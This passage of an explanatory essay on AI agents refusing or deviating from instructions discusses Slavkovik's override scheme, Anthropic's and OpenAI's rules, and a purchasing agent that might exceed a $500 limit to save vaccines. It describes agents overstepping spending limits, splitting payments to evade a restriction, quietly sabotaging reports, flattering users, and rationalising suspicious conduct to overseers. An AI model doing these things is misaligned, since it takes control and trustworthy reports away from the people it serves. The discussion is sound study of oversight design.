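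Slavkovik and colleagues focus on what happens after a machine refuses an instruction. They want the machine to justify its refusal, keep track of security risks and of who becomes liable, and let people override the refusal in certain cases, depending on the machine's reason for it.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
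| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| The act is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The task is inefficient | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user has to show that she has the authority and accept liability for the result. If the objection was ethical or legal, she also has to argue the point with the machine. Accepting liability gives her a reason to reconsider and leaves a record of who decided.

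The scheme works best when the person who insists is also the one who bears the risk. Holding a user liable for overriding an ethical objection does little for the people who receive phishing emails as a result. The ban on overriding objections about danger to others has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the machine having its facts right. If the agent won't cut the fridge's power because patients need the vaccines, the manager can't overrule it even if she knows the vaccines expired yesterday. Slavkovik and colleagues also waver about danger to the user. They generally let people accept such risks, but hold that nobody should be able to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car.

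Slavkovik and colleagues therefore disagree with Mirsky less about whether machines should ever disobey than about what needs the most attention. Mirsky emphasizes the machine's reasoning before it acts, while they emphasize the user's right of reply. The clinic needs both, but a right of reply is much more useful after a refusal than after a payment.

### The developers' rules

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its general-access Claude models. It is central to their training, though Anthropic warns that the models may not always live up to it. OpenAI's Model Spec, updated in October 2026, similarly describes how its GPT models should behave.

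Anthropic prefers judgement, saying that models facing new situations need to apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). OpenAI relies more on principles of action and on a "chain of command", which determines whose instructions apply when OpenAI, a developer and a user disagree. An earlier version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) required models to obey users and developers unless an instruction fell into a specific category that called for a refusal or a safer response. According to Mowshowitz (2026), the update to the Spec leaves the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

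Claude may refuse harmful requests, even from Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*. But it has to refuse openly. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which Anthropic asks Claude to behave as a "transparent conscientious objector" and never to do deliberately worse work while implying that it is doing its best. Users who know that Claude has declined can go elsewhere, but they won't know to do so if it quietly gives them a sabotaged report.

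Claude doesn't have to give its reasons for refusing if it thinks that unwise. Slavkovik and colleagues disagree, holding that it is meaningless to let machines refuse unless they can justify it. The firefighting game gives their view some support, since players regained more trust in the robot that explained why it couldn't come. Silence may still be wiser when the reason would help the person who asked to do harm, for example by telling a fraudster which words made the emails recognizable as phishing.

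OpenAI's updated Spec is more explicit about acting on a guess about what the user wants. It warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the model would be substituting its judgement for the user's. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it must not treat a prediction of the user's decision as the decision itself. It should also flag disagreements and support attempts to correct it or shut it down.

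This directly challenges constructive disobedience, because at 2 a.m. the purchasing agent could only predict what the manager would accept. Under a strict reading of OpenAI's rule, it should have kept ringing and let the vaccines warm. But Mowshowitz reports that under the new Spec, models should also follow both the letter and the spirit of their instructions. The $500 limit literally forbids the repair, though its spirit arguably favours it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases like this one.

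OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks for good judgement in situations that instructions don't explicitly address. That helps the agent choose a technician if the manager hasn't said which one to call, but it doesn't help much with the price, which she did address. The Spec also tells models not to get round a restriction indirectly or through delegation, so the agent couldn't split the bill into two payments of $310 or have another program pay it.

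Both companies prefer a model that openly declines to one that acts on its own, and Anthropic's caution about models that report wrongdoing is consistent with that.

### Should an agent hold back even when it is right?

Even if the agent is right, and knows it as well as any agent could, there is a case for holding back. The manager can't tell it apart from an agent that is equally confident but wrong, so any permission she gives would apply to both.

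Suppose every agent on the market reports 90% confidence before it deviates, but half of them are right 95% of the time and the other half 70%. Using the earlier figures, deviating is worth 4 with the better agents and −11 with the worse ones, an average of −3.5. Asking is worth 8.5 with the better agents and 6 with the worse ones. A rule against deviating would leave the better agents' users somewhat worse off, but it would benefit the worse agents' users much more. Independent logs and a record of past exceptions matter so much because they could help the manager find out which kind of agent she has and give a better one more freedom.

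A strict rule also makes faults easier to spot. If sound agents never exceed their limit, a single overspend proves that something is wrong. Once they may exceed it for good reasons, somebody has to investigate every overspend. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* worried that if Anthropic caught Claude doing something suspicious, the model could "come up with some complicated reason why it makes sense". The commenter thought some of the company's staff would believe it, and the company might never agree that it had a problem.

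The argument against rigid obedience is that it does damage too, and people notice. An agent that sticks to its instructions may let vaccines spoil, or leave the flour out of a cake because the flour cost a cent too much. Slavkovik and colleagues call a machine that always does as it is told "possibly unsafe" as well as less useful. Mirsky points to a version of ChatGPT that agreed with its users so readily that OpenAI had to correct it, though flattering someone is different from carrying out a harmful order.

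Obedience can also reduce trust, which the earlier comparison left out. Readers of the warehouse story trusted the robot that blocked the fire exit less than the one that refused. If obeying a bad instruction lowers trust as much as deviating does, obeying is worth 0.9 × −3, or −2.7, instead of zero, and the advantage of deviating grows from 1 to 3.7.

This is a good argument against blind obedience, but a weak one against an agent that asks, since that agent is still worth 8. It also doesn't make the average agent in the mixed market better than an obedient one, because −3.5 is still slightly worse than the loss from obeying. Holding back is therefore a sound default as long as users can't check an agent's judgement and somebody is there to answer. It is hardest to defend when the agent can undo its action, a mistake would do little harm and nobody is awake to answer.

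### Exceptions agreed in advance

The manager can deal with much of that last case before it happens. Like a guide-dog handler, she could accept some departures from the start, by writing down when the agent may exceed its limit. A payment on those terms follows her instructions, so it is no longer a violation. She might agree to something like this:

| Term | For the vaccine fridge | What it guards against |
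|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two separate thermometers stay above 8°C for 20 minutes | A faulty sensor |
| Contact | The agent rings the manager and the nurse on duty, and neither answers within ten minutes | Acting alone when it could have asked |
| Emergency limit | Up to $1,000 a month, paid to a technician on an agreed list | An expensive mistake or a fake invoice |
| Notice | A message with the readings and the price, sent before the payment | Learning about it from the bank |
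| Review | The manager checks the readings and the bill the next morning | A bad exception that stays in force |

Under these terms, little trust should be at stake when the agent does what she has allowed, so L falls towards zero. If the emergency limit also reduces the harm from a mistake from 50 to 10, acting alone is worth 9 − 1 = 8, the same as asking. Nobody appears to have tested whether people react this calmly to an exception they agreed to, and a manager who signed the terms a year ago may have forgotten them.

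Slavkovik and colleagues describe three ways to build such limits into a machine, although they had refusals in mind. A designer can give the machine a fixed list of cases, which is simple but handles unexpected situations badly. The designer can also set thresholds, such as a temperature or a battery level, that trigger a closer look. Or the machine can learn from experience which cases deserve a closer look. The first two have an advantage for a spending limit because the manager can read the terms before she accepts them, whereas an agent that learned its own exceptions would again have to guess what she wants.

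Written terms also make the agent's decision easier to judge afterward. If the agent pays for the repair when only one thermometer is above 8°C, the readings show that it broke the terms, and the manager doesn't have to decide how persuasive its reasons are. If both were above 8°C and the repair still proved unnecessary, the fault lies in the terms, and she can change them.

No list of exceptions will cover everything, and if she widens the exceptions after each surprise, she will eventually have, in effect, a $1,000 limit. For emergencies that nobody thought of, such as a burst pipe, she could add a default rule that lets the agent take any step she can reverse the next day, but requires it to report the step immediately and keep calling until someone answers.
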